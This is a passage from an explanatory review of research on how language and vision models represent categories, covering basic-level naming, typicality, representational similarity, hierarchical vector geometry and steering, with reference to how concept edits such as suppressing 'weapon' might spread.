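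The models often made up expressions. On average, a third of those they listed never occurred in a large collection of Italian text, so the researchers counted them as invalid. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave valid answers 82 percent of the time. It tended to extend patterns, for example from a candelabrum with five arms to one with 13. The researchers also compared the five types that models and people produced most readily. Nemo 12B had the highest overlap with people, at 24 percent. It did much better on dogs, sharing three of its five breeds with the Italians (labrador, German shepherd and golden retriever), but it had beagle and Siberian husky where they had dachshund and chihuahua. It is hard to say how low 24 percent is without knowing how well two groups of Italians would match each other, and the models had learned mostly from other languages.

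Pedrotti and colleagues also ran the task in reverse. They gave the models up to ten types that people had listed, then checked which category name made the sentence "... are types of ..." most probable. The models picked the right basic-level name 84 to 98 percent of the time, out of 187 options, but the right superordinate name only 38 to 64 percent of the time, out of 12. The researchers point out that this gap could have a simpler explanation than a basic-level advantage. The names of subordinates often contain the basic-level word, as *abete di Natale* ("Christmas fir") contains *abete*, and "fir" probably appears near such names in the models' training text far more often than "plant" does. A cleaner test would use only names that don't contain the basic-level word, such as "beagle".

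### Right about the fish, wrong about the vertebrate

A model may name an animal correctly but fail to place it in a broader category. In one example from *The LLM Bottleneck* (Tan, Qing and Gong, 2025), a model recognizes an anemone fish but does not classify it as a vertebrate. The paper tests models with about a million four-choice questions that ask them to classify the same picture at every level of a hierarchy. The wrong options are the labels from the same level as the right one that an image-matching model found most similar to the picture. The paper then compares how often a model gets the narrowest label right with how often it gets every label right, from the top of the hierarchy to the bottom.

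On plants, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the largest open model in the test, named the species correctly for 55 percent of pictures, and got both the species and all five broader levels right for 33 percent. GPT-4o scored 63 and 36 percent. The newer Qwen3-VL models were no more consistent than Qwen2.5-VL models of about the same size. The scores for all levels are low partly because a mistake at any level counts as a failure. If the 72B model's errors at the five broader levels were independent, it would have to be right about 90 percent of the time at each one to produce these figures. It did better on everyday animals from ImageNet, a standard image collection, where it got every broader label right about 80 percent of the time when it got the narrowest one right.

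Models did by far the worst on human-made objects, relative to how well they recognized them. Qwen identified 86 percent of them at the narrowest level but got the whole path right for only 21 percent. The questions themselves seem to be at fault. Li, Zheng and Ling (2026), in *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning*, left these questions out of their own study because many had more than one defensible answer. For a desktop computer, the options included "machine", "electronic device" and "electronic equipment", and only "machine" counted as correct. GPT-4o's results support this criticism. When Tan and colleagues replaced the pictures with the names of what they showed, GPT-4o got the whole path right for 97 to 99 percent of items in the biological taxonomies but only 42 percent of human-made objects. If the low scores did reflect how models organize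 objects, they would matter a great deal for an edit to "weapon".

The text version also helped to locate the problem in open models. Even when given the species name, the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B got the full path right for only 64 percent of plants. But simple classifiers that Tan and colleagues trained on its internal representations of the names recovered the hierarchy almost perfectly in the deeper layers. Because these classifiers learn from the correct taxonomy, their success shows that the representations contain more of the hierarchy than the model's answers reflect, but not that the model uses this information.

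Li and colleagues closed much of the gap by training the same 7B model to work down the hierarchy to a species, then use that species to answer each question. Although they trained it only on plants, its whole-path score rose from 18 to 63 percent on plants and from 19 to 44 percent on animals, which beat the untrained model ten times its size. In a preliminary experiment, they had trained a model to write out a plant's full classification from a picture. The whole list was right 79 percent of the time when the model got the species right by itself, and over 99 percent of the time when they supplied the species. So the model could usually find the categories above a species once it had the name in words, but it didn't reliably do so from the picture.

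Biological ranks are also a poor substitute for the levels in Rosch's experiments. Many people clearly have a category of dogs and call a beagle a dog, but couldn't name the beagle's taxonomic order.

### Typical members in models' answers

Tests of typicality began with much smaller language models. In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) gave models from the BERT and GPT-2 generation the start of a sentence, such as "A robin is a", and measured the probability of "bird" as the next word. They used the 565 items that Rosch's participants had rated in 1975. The probability was higher for typical members, but the correlation with human ratings was modest, between 0.24 and 0.41. A model that only counted sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia matched the ratings almost as well as some of the smaller neural networks. Much of the effect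 may therefore come from which words tend to follow each other.

In their other test, Misra and colleagues gave a model an invented fact, such as "Robins can dax", and measured the probability it then assigned to "All birds can dax". This probability tended to be higher when the fact was about a more typical member, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.45 after the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to repeat recent words. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. This is the behavioral test closest to an edit, since it measures how a change to one member affects the category, but the change is only in the prompt.

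Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, repeated the sentence test with 50 variants of each model, which they made by randomly switching off a tenth of its units. The strength of the typicality effect correlated with how common a category's members were in the training text, at 0.70 across all ten categories and 0.98 without "tool" and "toy". An item's own frequency was unrelated to its typicality, so typical items weren't just the common ones. Roberts and colleagues suspect that "tool" and "toy" don't fit because they are not basic-level names for many of their members. But the same is true of "furniture" and "vehicle", which do fit. With only ten categories, it is safer to rely on the 0.70 figure.

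More recent tests have found closer matches. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (Vemuri, Shah and Varma, 2024) compared human ratings with models' internal representations across 27 categories. Text models matched the ratings better than vision models did, and combinations of the two did better still. Heyman and Heyman (2024) asked ChatGPT for typicality ratings and found correlations of 0.60 to 0.64 with human ratings. These are well above what Misra and colleagues found, but ChatGPT is a much larger model, and its training data may have included published ratings or discussions of them.

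Typicality below the basic level seems harder for models. Pedrotti and colleagues paired the type that Italians came up with most readily with the one they came up with least readily, such as a glass tumbler and a shot glass, and checked which one a model gave a higher probability of being "a type of glass". On average, the models matched people's preference about 61 percent of the time when people clearly favored one type and 47 percent when they barely favored either. Guessing would give 50 percent.

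The newest evidence concerns typical properties rather than typical members. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) had twelve models rate how characteristic various properties are of a category. Laying eggs is characteristic of ducks even though only some ducks do it, whereas most cars have radios but a radio isn't part of what makes something a car. Seven models rated properties like laying eggs as more characteristic than properties like having a radio, even after the analysis controlled for how common each model thought the properties were. These seven models' ratings therefore depend on more than perceived frequency.

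### How a model could copy the names without the categories

A model may use "dog" more often than "beagle" or "animal" only because the people who wrote its training captions did. Suppose that 90 percent of captions for photographs of beagles contain "dog", 7 percent contain "beagle" and 3 percent contain "animal". A model trained to predict these words does best by giving "dog" a probability of about 90 percent. It will then produce "dog" about 90 percent of the time if it samples from those probabilities, or nearly always if it picks the most probable word.

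Two models could learn to call every dog "dog" equally well, even if their internal organization was very different. One might represent all dogs similarly and link that shared pattern to the word. The other might represent each breed quite separately and link each one to the same word. The names they give couldn't distinguish the two models, but an edit might. If a developer suppressed the representation of beagles, the first model would probably get worse at recognizing poodles too, and the second might not.

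There is some direct evidence that the language component of a model affects the names it uses. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models agree with people on the names of prototypical colors but much less on others, and that the choice of language model affects the names independently of how the model processes images. But language is probably not the whole explanation. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) studied how models name the superordinate categories of pictured objects and attribute this ability to the combination of the structure of language and the information in the input.

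Training a model on captions that use "animal", "dog" and "beagle" equally often would test the copying explanation. If the model still learned "dog" fastest, or confused breeds with each other more than it confused dogs with cats, the captions' preference for "dog" could not be the reason. None of these naming studies controlled the captions this way.

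## Similarity and clustering inside models

Researchers can't tell from the names a model uses whether it represents all dogs alike or each breed separately, so they have to examine its representations. They usually use representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists developed to compare brains with each other and with models. A brain scan and a neural network produce lists of numbers that differ in length and units, so researchers can't compare the lists directly. Instead, they measure how similarly each system represents different pairs of things, then compare those patterns across systems.

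### Comparing two tables of similarities

Take four items: a dog, a cat, a car and a bus. They form six pairs. To fill in the human table, researchers ask people how similar the members of each pair are. To fill in the model's table, they give the model a picture or name of each item, record its representation at some layer and calculate the similarity of each pair. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With invented numbers, the tables might look like this:

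| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Car and bus | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Dog and car | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Cat and car | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Dog and bus | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Cat and bus | 0.05 | 0.32 |

The last step is to correlate the two columns. Many studies use a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs, because human and model scores are not on comparable scales. Here the orders differ by two swaps, which gives a rank correlation of 0.89. Identical orders would give 1.

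This table can show only whether the model separates animals from vehicles. To look for a basic-level boundary, researchers need narrower items, such as two breeds of dog and two kinds of bird. The invented world of eight items has these, and its cosine similarities are easy to work out:

| Pair | Basic-heavy world | Even world |
|---|---|---|
| Beagle and poodle (same basic category) | 0.88 | 0.67 |
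| Beagle and robin (same superordinate category) | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Beagle and canoe (nothing in common) | 0 | 0 |

The left column shows what a basic-level boundary looks like. Similarity is high within dogs, drops steeply between dogs and birds, and then falls only a little more. In the even world, it falls by a third at every step. The pairs are in the same order in both worlds, so the rank correlation between their full tables is exactly 1. The ordinary correlation, which takes the sizes of the numbers into account, is 0.90. A model could therefore match people's table perfectly by rank without having a basic-level boundary.

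In a large table of randomly chosen objects, most pairs are unrelated, like a beagle and a canoe, so a model can score fairly well by getting only the broad divisions right. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) points out that earlier comparisons of networks with people had mostly left open whether the networks distinguish kinds of animal as people do or only separate animals from vehicles.

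### Category levels in the visual cortex

A more direct approach is to measure how sharp the boundaries are at each level. Iordan, Greene and colleagues (2015) did this for people in *Basic Level Category Structure Emerges Gradually across Human Ventral Visual Cortex*. They scanned ten volunteers' brains while showing them photographs of 32 kinds of things: eight each of dogs, flowers, planes and shoes. They measured the sharpness of the boundaries at each level as the average correlation between brain responses to things in the same category, minus the average correlation for things in different categories.

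In the first visual area of the cortex, the subordinate level had the sharpest boundaries, probably because two pugs share colors and outlines. In later areas, the basic level's boundaries became about as sharp. In a region that responds strongly to objects, they were slightly sharper than the subordinate level's, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.07). The result was clearer for a simple classifier that the researchers trained on the same responses, which did best at the basic level after they adjusted for guessing.

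Their second experiment used only large human-made things (vehicles, furniture and musical instruments) and replaced the backgrounds with visual noise. The basic and subordinate boundaries in the object region were equally sharp, even though the researchers had dropped the items for which people showed the weakest basic-level advantage. In both experiments, the basic level generally had sharper boundaries than the superordinate level. In the first, however, the superordinates were "natural" and "man-made", which are so much broader than "animal" or "vehicle" that a basic-level advantage over them was easy to find.

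If the human visual cortex has no clear peak at the basic level, we shouldn't demand one from a model. The cortex may not encode categories at all. In the talk *Perceptual distances, not categories, encoded along the human ventral visual pathway*, Wilson (2026) argued that these areas preserve graded visual similarity and that categories arise when other processes read it out. Wilson found the same arrangement in image classifiers, where categories appeared only at the final decision stage. If that is right, an edit to a classifier's last layer might spread by category, while an edit to an earlier layer would spread by visual similarity.

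### Good clusters and weak typicality in language models

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind for language models. It covers more than 40 models, with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, tested on 1,049 items in 34 categories. The items and their typicality ratings came from Rosch's studies of 1973 and 1975 and from McCloskey and Glucksberg. The researchers used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort each model's representations of the items into as many clusters as there were human categories.

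They scored the clusters by adjusted mutual information, which measures how much knowing an item's cluster helps predict its human category, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. The score is 1 when the two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than chance. The average was about 0.45 for the models' input word vectors, which don't yet reflect context, and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a 2018 model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, which are older still and give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it, did about as well as recent models. So a good deal of this structure can be learned from word co-occurrence alone.

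The clusters also form early in training. In the language model OLMo-7B, agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. Agreement then rose slowly, while the layer with the highest agreement moved from the 29th to the 23rd. A developer who wants to edit a category at the layer where it is clearest would have to find that layer in each model.

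Shani and colleagues correlated people's typicality ratings with the cosine similarity between each item and its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird". The rank correlation was below 0.2 for most models, though BERT reached 0.38 with its input vectors. The layers that separated categories best did worse on typicality than the input vectors. Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss their internal structure.

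I'd put this more narrowly: the *names* of categories are poor stand-ins for their centers.

The test compares "robin" with the word "bird", which can differ from the average bird because "bird" appears in contexts where "robin" doesn't. A more direct test would measure each item's distance from the average of the category's members.

Other ways of obtaining representations have given closer matches. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) took representations from models as they worked out which concept a prompt described, and found that these predicted human judgments well. Vemuri and colleagues also found closer matches with typicality ratings. The weak correlations may therefore be due as much to the method of measurement as to the models.

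The study also can't isolate the basic level. "Furniture" and "weapon" are superordinate categories, while the students in the 1976 experiments treated "bird" as basic. The study assigns each item to a category at only one level, so the clusters can't show whether a model groups beagles more tightly with dogs or with animals in general.

### A score for compression

Shani and colleagues also asked how efficiently the groupings compress information. They scored each grouping with a formula in which lower is better:

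$$\mathcal{L}=I(X;C)+\beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2$$

The first term is the number of bits of information an item's cluster gives about which item it is. The second is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the center of its cluster. As the clusters get smaller, the first term grows and the second shrinks. The weight β sets the balance between them, and the researchers used 1.

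A grouping's score is its number of bits plus its spread, and lower is better. In the basic-heavy world, two groups of four (animals and vehicles) score 1 + 3.75 = 4.75, four groups of two (dogs, birds, cars and boats) score 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, and eight single items score 3 + 0 = 3. The basic level, with four groups, therefore scores best. In the even world, the totals are 4.75, 3.5 and 3, so the narrowest level, with single items, scores best.

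These results depend on the scale of the vectors. Doubling the length of every vector would leave the cosine similarities unchanged but quadruple the spread. The basic level in the basic-heavy world would then have a value of 4, and single items would become the preferred level. The formula can identify a preferred level only if there is an independent reason for the choice of β.

The models' clusters had lower scores than the human categories, whatever the number of clusters. Shani and colleagues infer that models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories that preserve more meaning. But people don't supply the vectors the formula needs, so the spread of a human category has to be calculated from a model's vectors. K-means is designed to minimize spread among those same vectors, which gives its clusters a built-in advantage. The result shows that human categories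 aren't the most compact way to group a model's vectors, but it is much weaker evidence about how people organize concepts.

### Where vision models disagree with people

For images, researchers often use the odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures and choose the one least like the other two. Researchers get a model's choice by finding the two pictures whose representations are most similar and taking the third as the odd one out. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time.

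Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, collected such judgments from 473 people for three kinds of triplet. In the coarse kind, the pictures came from three broadly different categories. In the fine kind, they came from the same category. In the class-boundary kind, two pictures belonged together and the third came from a different class. The researchers then compared people's majority choices with those of several vision models, before and after retraining:

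| Kind of triplet | Original models | Retrained models | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Class boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others. A model can score higher than this because the majority choice is more consistent than any one person's.

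The original models did worst on the coarse triplets, where one scored barely above chance, and best on class boundaries, which classifiers are trained to learn. Two multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models. The three kinds of triplet don't correspond to the superordinate, basic and subordinate levels, so these scores can't show a basic-level advantage. They do suggest that a vision model can separate its classes well while capturing little of how they fit into broader categories.

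To retrain the models, Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted the representations of one strong vision model until they predicted human odd-one-out choices. They used the adjusted representations to sort about a million photographs into clusters. From these they made ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. They then trained other models to reproduce the adjusted model's similarities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

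This retraining moved the representations according to the category hierarchy. Pictures from the same basic category moved closer together, pictures that shared only a superordinate category moved somewhat closer, and pictures from different superordinate categories moved apart. In one model, lizards were originally near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colors or backgrounds, but after retraining they were near other animals. This was partly by design, since the triplets came from clusters meant to approximate superordinate categories. Still, Google DeepMind (2025), announcing the paper's publication in *Nature*, stressed that retraining also made models more robust and better at generalizing.

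One of the generalization tests, which trains a classifier on some subgroups of a category and tests it on others, resembles downward spread. The retrained models did better on it. If edits generalize the same way, removing "lizard" from the original model might affect similar-looking plants more than other animals, and retraining might reverse that. Muttenthaler and colleagues didn't edit any concepts, so this is a guess.

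Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, used the odd-one-out task to find the dimensions along which models compare objects. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 descriptions of 1,854 everyday objects and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 pictures of them, and collected 4.7 million choices from each model. They already had as many choices from people. They then scored every object on 66 dimensions, using only non-negative scores, and adjusted the scores to predict the choices as well as possible. Most of the dimensions were easy to label, for example as "animal-related" or "food-related".

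Du and colleagues used these numbers to assign each object to whichever of 18 broad categories had the nearest average. They were right 83 percent of the time for ChatGPT, 78 percent for Gemini and 87 percent for people. An average, or prototype, is therefore a fairly good summary of a broad category for all three, although they didn't test whether stored examples would do better. ChatGPT's result may be partly due to the descriptions, which came from dictionaries and encyclopedias and so often named an object's broader category.

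People relied more on color and shape than the models did. The models had some narrower dimensions, such as separate ones for vegetables and fruits where people had more general food dimensions. That doesn't put the models at the basic level, since "fruit" was a superordinate category in the 1976 study. The dimensions describe how the models answered, which may differ from how they represent objects internally.

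### How training labels shape the structure

Image classifiers learn from the labels their developers choose. The standard ImageNet set has 1,000 classes, including 118 kinds of dog but no class for dogs in general. In *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition*, Wang and Cottrell (2015) asked online workers to sort the labels in ImageNet's hierarchy by level. They settled disagreements by hand and got 308 basic-level categories. They then trained a network on these categories first and on the original 1,000 classes second.

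The network trained first on basic-level categories had the correct class among its top five guesses 82.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.1 percent for a network trained only on the 1,000 classes. About half of this gain came from the additional training, since a network trained for twice as long reached 81.2 percent, as did one that started with 305 random categories. Most of the rest depended on a shortcut that set each breed's initial output weights to those for "dog". Without it, the network reached 81.5 percent. Basic-level training therefore added little to the final accuracy through its effect on the inner layers, though accuracy is an indirect measure of how a network organizes its representations.

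Peterson and colleagues examined the representations directly, using the same 308 categories and a newer network. Dogs formed several separate clusters in the version trained on the 1,000 narrow classes, but one tight cluster in the version trained on basic-level labels. The basic-level version also separated natural things from artificial ones, a division that wasn't in the labels. It explained 57 percent of the variation in people's similarity ratings for 120 pictures, compared with 38 percent for the other version.

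The two measures didn't always agree. Peterson and colleagues also tuned the last block of layers in the basic-level network for the narrow classes. The tuned network still grouped dogs into one cluster, but it explained only 41 percent of the variation in the ratings. Tuning the narrow-class network with basic-level labels raised its figure to 57 percent. The final stage of training therefore strongly affected how well the networks matched people's ratings, even though most of the weights stayed fixed. Safety edits often come at the end of training too, so they could also change the similarities a developer had hoped to use to predict the edits' effects.

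The basic level itself may not have been responsible for the match. The basic-level network had fewer classes as well as broader ones, and an earlier study had found about as good a match using a different network that learned only narrow classes. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) separates some of these factors by changing only the number of classes across networks trained with the same design, pictures and settings. A few very broad classes were enough for a close match with brain recordings from two macaques and eight people.

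The researchers made those classes by dividing pictures along the main lines of variation in another network's representations, or even in the raw pixels, so they weren't human categories at any level. A model can therefore match the brain closely without basic-level labels. Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that models trained on Ecoset, whose categories are mostly basic-level, did poorly on their odd-one-out triplets, so training on such labels doesn't guarantee a match with people.

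Training on category labels may also discard information. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) found that models based on language models best matched people's similarity judgments of scenes. The paper suggests that networks trained on categories do worse because they reduce a scene to a set of unrelated labels. If training treats every class as equally different from every other, only visual resemblance places poodles closer to beagles than to canoes.

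### Using similarity tables to predict edits

A developer who wants to know how far an edit to "gun" will spread can start with the model's similarity table. According to the inner-product account, the row for "gun" should predict which concepts a small edit affects most, if the table comes from the part of the model being edited. To test this, the developer could use that row to rank rifles, swords and kitchen knives by their similarity to "gun", make the edit, and check whether the effects follow the same order.

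A high correlation between the model's similarity table and human ratings is less useful for predicting how far an edit spreads. It summarizes thousands of pairs in one number, while the developer needs to know about the few pairs closest to the edited concept. A rank correlation also leaves out the size of the differences, which determines the spread. Human ratings would help only if they predicted effects that the model's own table missed.

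Even a similarity table built from a model's own representations may be a poor guide to its behavior. Du and colleagues compared two tables for the vision-language model Qwen2-VL, one from its answers in the odd-one-out task and one from the representations in its image-processing part. The tables correlated at only 0.38, and the answers matched people much better than the representations did (0.70 compared with 0.42). Later processing evidently changes which objects the model treats as alike, so an edit's effects on the model's answers might not follow the similarities in the image-processing part.

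How closely a model matches people does not reliably predict how it generalizes. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, a 2023 survey by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, describes a U-shaped relationship in which models that matched people very closely or very poorly could learn well from a few examples, while those in between needed more data.

A similarity table doesn't show where in the representation space a concept lies. Rotating the whole space would change the vectors but not the similarities between them. A developer who wants to suppress "weapon" by steering needs to know which direction to use and whether that direction also represents "gun" and "knife".

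## How models encode that one concept contains another

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two concepts contains the other. Every dog is an animal, but most animals aren't dogs. A developer who suppresses "animal" presumably wants to affect dogs too, while one who suppresses "dog" doesn't want to affect animals in general. Researchers have therefore looked for some other trace of containment in models' representations.

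### A vector for each category

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proposed a geometric account of how models encode that one concept contains another. A language model stores an output vector for each word in its vocabulary. The larger the inner product between that vector and the model's internal state, the more likely the model is to choose that word next. Park and colleagues studied these vectors after rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction.

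They represent a category such as "animal" as a vector with a definite length. A set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, forms a polytope, which is a flat-sided shape with one category at each corner (a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four). For containment, they start from what steering ought to do. Steering from "bird" to "fish" should change which kind of animal the model writes about, but not how likely it is to write about an animal at all. On this view, the vector of a narrower category is the vector of the broader one plus something orthogonal to it, meaning at right angles:

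$$\ell_{\text{parent}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{child}}-\ell_{\text{parent}})=0$$

Suppose the vector for "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "mammal" is (1, 1, 0) and "dog" is (1, 1, 1). The mammal vector is the animal vector plus (0, 1, 0), which is orthogonal to the animal vector. The dog vector is the mammal vector plus (0, 0, 1), which is orthogonal to both the mammal and animal vectors. Each category's vector is therefore the vector of the category above it plus a new orthogonal component.

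If this held exactly, every animal would have the same inner product with the animal vector. The vector would perfectly separate animals from non-animals but would not measure how typical each animal is. Robins and penguins would score equally on "bird", whereas in the theory of Saxe and colleagues, typical birds lie further along the bird axis.

The geometry also affects how a developer should build an edit. Let "cat" be the mammal vector plus a cat part, and "bird" the animal vector plus a bird part. The table shows how strongly each one still scores on "animal" after two possible edits to "dog":

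| | Before the edit | After deleting the whole dog vector | After deleting only what "dog" adds to "mammal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

Deleting the whole dog vector makes cats and birds less animal-like too, because that vector includes the animal part. Deleting only the dog part turns dogs into unspecific mammals and leaves the other animals alone. (An edit that moved "dog" to a new parent would have to replace the inherited parts and keep the dog part.)

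This geometry does not single out a basic level. In the invented worlds of eight items, a dog has all the features that animals share plus some that only dogs have, so the difference between "dog" and "animal" is always orthogonal to "animal". The basic-heavy and even worlds therefore both fit the formula perfectly, but their steps differ in length. In the basic-heavy world, the step from animal to dog is 2.4 long and the step from dog to beagle is 1, while in the even world both are 1.7. A search for a basic level would have to compare these lengths, which the orthogonality test does not measure.

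### Does the geometry need a hierarchy?

Park and colleagues tested their formula on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. In the models Gemma and Llama 3, the difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's was close to orthogonal to the parent's vector, but not when the parents were shuffled.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports the same orthogonality and polytopes almost everywhere, even in groups of words that shouldn't have them. One test set sorts emotion words under headings such as joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions.

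A short calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose all word vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. Let the parent be the average of the vectors for any 100 words, related or not, and let the child be the average of any ten of those vectors. The parent's inner product is 1/100 with both the child and itself, so the difference between child and parent is orthogonal to the parent. A parent made from other words would fail the test, so shuffling the parents can't rule out this explanation. Park and colleagues estimate their vectors by a more elaborate method than averaging, so the calculation may not account for all of their result.

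Nava and Wyart explain the pattern with word statistics. In their theory, how often two words appear near each other, adjusted for how common each word is, depends only on the number of steps between them in the WordNet tree. In their fit for words about organisms, each step multiplies this measure by about 0.29. From this, they prove that the first principal component, the direction along which the word vectors vary most, reflects only how general a word is. The next component separates the two broadest branches, such as plants and animals. Later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees, and then finer groups.

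Nava and Wyart found this order in simple word vectors and in Gemma 2B, using small trees of 15 words. When they applied Park's test to vectors built only from their fitted curve, the differences were again nearly orthogonal to the parents, though not exactly orthogonal even without noise. So a model could acquire this geometry from word co-occurrence, without any special mechanism for containment.

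No level stands out in this account. In a seven-word tree of organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish, the plant–animal split has about 1.5 times the variance of the bird–fish split under the fitted values. Birds, fish and trees were basic categories for the students Rosch tested, so the split between basic categories ranks below the broader one. The theory couldn't have produced any other result, because it treats every step in the tree alike. It also assumes that neighboring categories are positively similar, while Saxe and colleagues showed that a basic-level split can outrank a broader one only if neighboring categories are negatively similar. Whether real word statistics have an unusually large step at the basic level remains open.

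Co-occurrence is symmetric, so it can't by itself show which of two words is broader. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) tries to infer this order from attributes. If "dog" scores highly on the attribute directions of "animal", the method infers that dogs are animals. It can also combine two concepts to find a broader one. Sparrow and robin give "avian", while dog and wolf give "predator", though a biologist would probably say "canine". The inferred relations match WordNet well, which suggests that a model's representations hold information about which concepts contain others, even if no single vector marks it.

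### Neurons that siblings share

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, studied individual neurons in Pythia language models using a method also known as ExpertLens. For each concept, they gave the models 400 sentences about it and 1,000 about other things. A neuron counted as an expert on the concept if its activation separated the two sets well enough. In the largest model, the overlap between two concepts' expert neurons correlated at 0.79 with human similarity ratings, close to the 0.84 agreement among people.

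The researchers then tested ten broad categories with four members each. Of the neurons that were experts on all of dog, cat, horse and cheetah, 42 percent were also experts on "animal". Across the ten categories, this share ranged from 32 percent for occupations to 76 percent for sports, with vehicles at 74 percent. When the researchers assigned members to categories at random, the share stayed below 15 percent, so the overlap follows the hierarchy.

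However, siblings overlapped even more with each other. "Motorcycle" and "bicycle" shared a larger proportion of their experts than either shared with "vehicle", and the same was true of "dog" and "cat" compared with "animal". One likely reason is that sentences about motorcycles and bicycles tend to mention roads and riders, while sentences about vehicles are more varied. If edits followed this overlap, they would spread more strongly sideways than downward, so switching off the experts on "motorcycle" would affect bicycles more than switching off the experts on "vehicle" would. Fedzechkina and colleagues didn't test this by switching neurons off. Each of their lists also had only two levels, so their results can't show whether the basic level is special.

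### Steering a parent concept

*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) provides direct evidence that steering along one direction spreads to others according to their similarity. Kozlowski and Boutyline built 32 directions from pairs of opposites, such as beautiful and ugly or soft and hard. They steered words along one direction and measured how the model's descriptions changed on the others. These side effects tracked the cosine similarity between the directions, as the inner-product account predicts. Both the intended effects and the side effects were much weaker in the larger of two Llama models. The experiment didn't test containment, because neither concept in a pair of opposites contains the other.

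*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) tested containment in mathematics, where it is exact. For example, every field is a ring, but not every ring is a field. To get a vector for each concept, Gangloff averaged a model's activations over texts about that concept and subtracted the average over all concepts. For 12 pairs of a parent concept and a child concept it contains, Gangloff then added or subtracted the parent's vector while the model continued a text about the child. Gangloff then ran the model on the text it had generated, without steering, and measured how far its activations had moved along each of 136 concept vectors.

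Within a narrow range of steering strengths, the parent concept that Gangloff steered moved more on average than its children, siblings and ancestors, and much more than unrelated concepts. But its median rank by amount of movement was only 17th to 48th of the 136 concepts, depending on the setting. This is partly a problem with the measurement, since the parent ranked only 44th to 86th even when Gangloff inserted real sentences about it instead of steering.

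The text itself changed little. In the smaller of the two models, adding the parent's vector raised the frequency of its name from 0.51 to about 0.7 per 100 words, and subtracting it lowered the frequency to as little as 0.33. Gangloff used another AI model as a judge, and it detected the subtraction but not the addition. Even for subtraction, random directions affected the judge more than half as much as the parent's vector did.

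The vectors encoded how closely related two concepts are, but not which one contains the other. Texts about a concept scored no higher on its ancestors than on unrelated concepts the same number of steps away. The vectors also lacked Park's orthogonality, since the cosine that should have been 0 was about −0.67 for real parents and −0.70 for unrelated concepts.

Yet the models do represent membership. Gangloff trained a simple classifier (a probe) on a model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones, then tested it on structures it hadn't seen in training. The probe could separate true statements, such as "the integers form an abelian group", from similar but false statements about groups that aren't abelian. On the larger model, the probe scored 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

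A vector built from texts about weapons might likewise encode concepts related to weapons without marking which of them are weapons. Vectors could capture everyday categories better than mathematical ones, though. Hu and colleagues found that changing the prompt shifts the representations of concrete words in more consistent directions than those of abstract words, so one vector may summarize "gun" better than the mathematical term "ring".

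### How a parent feature goes missing

Many researchers look for concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that they train on a model's activations. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a long list of learned directions. An encoder calculates how active each feature should be, and a decoder adds up the features' directions in proportion to their activity. In a common version, training minimizes

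$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

where a is the original activation, â is the reconstruction and f_i is the activity of feature i. The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every active feature and so keeps most of them off for any given input.

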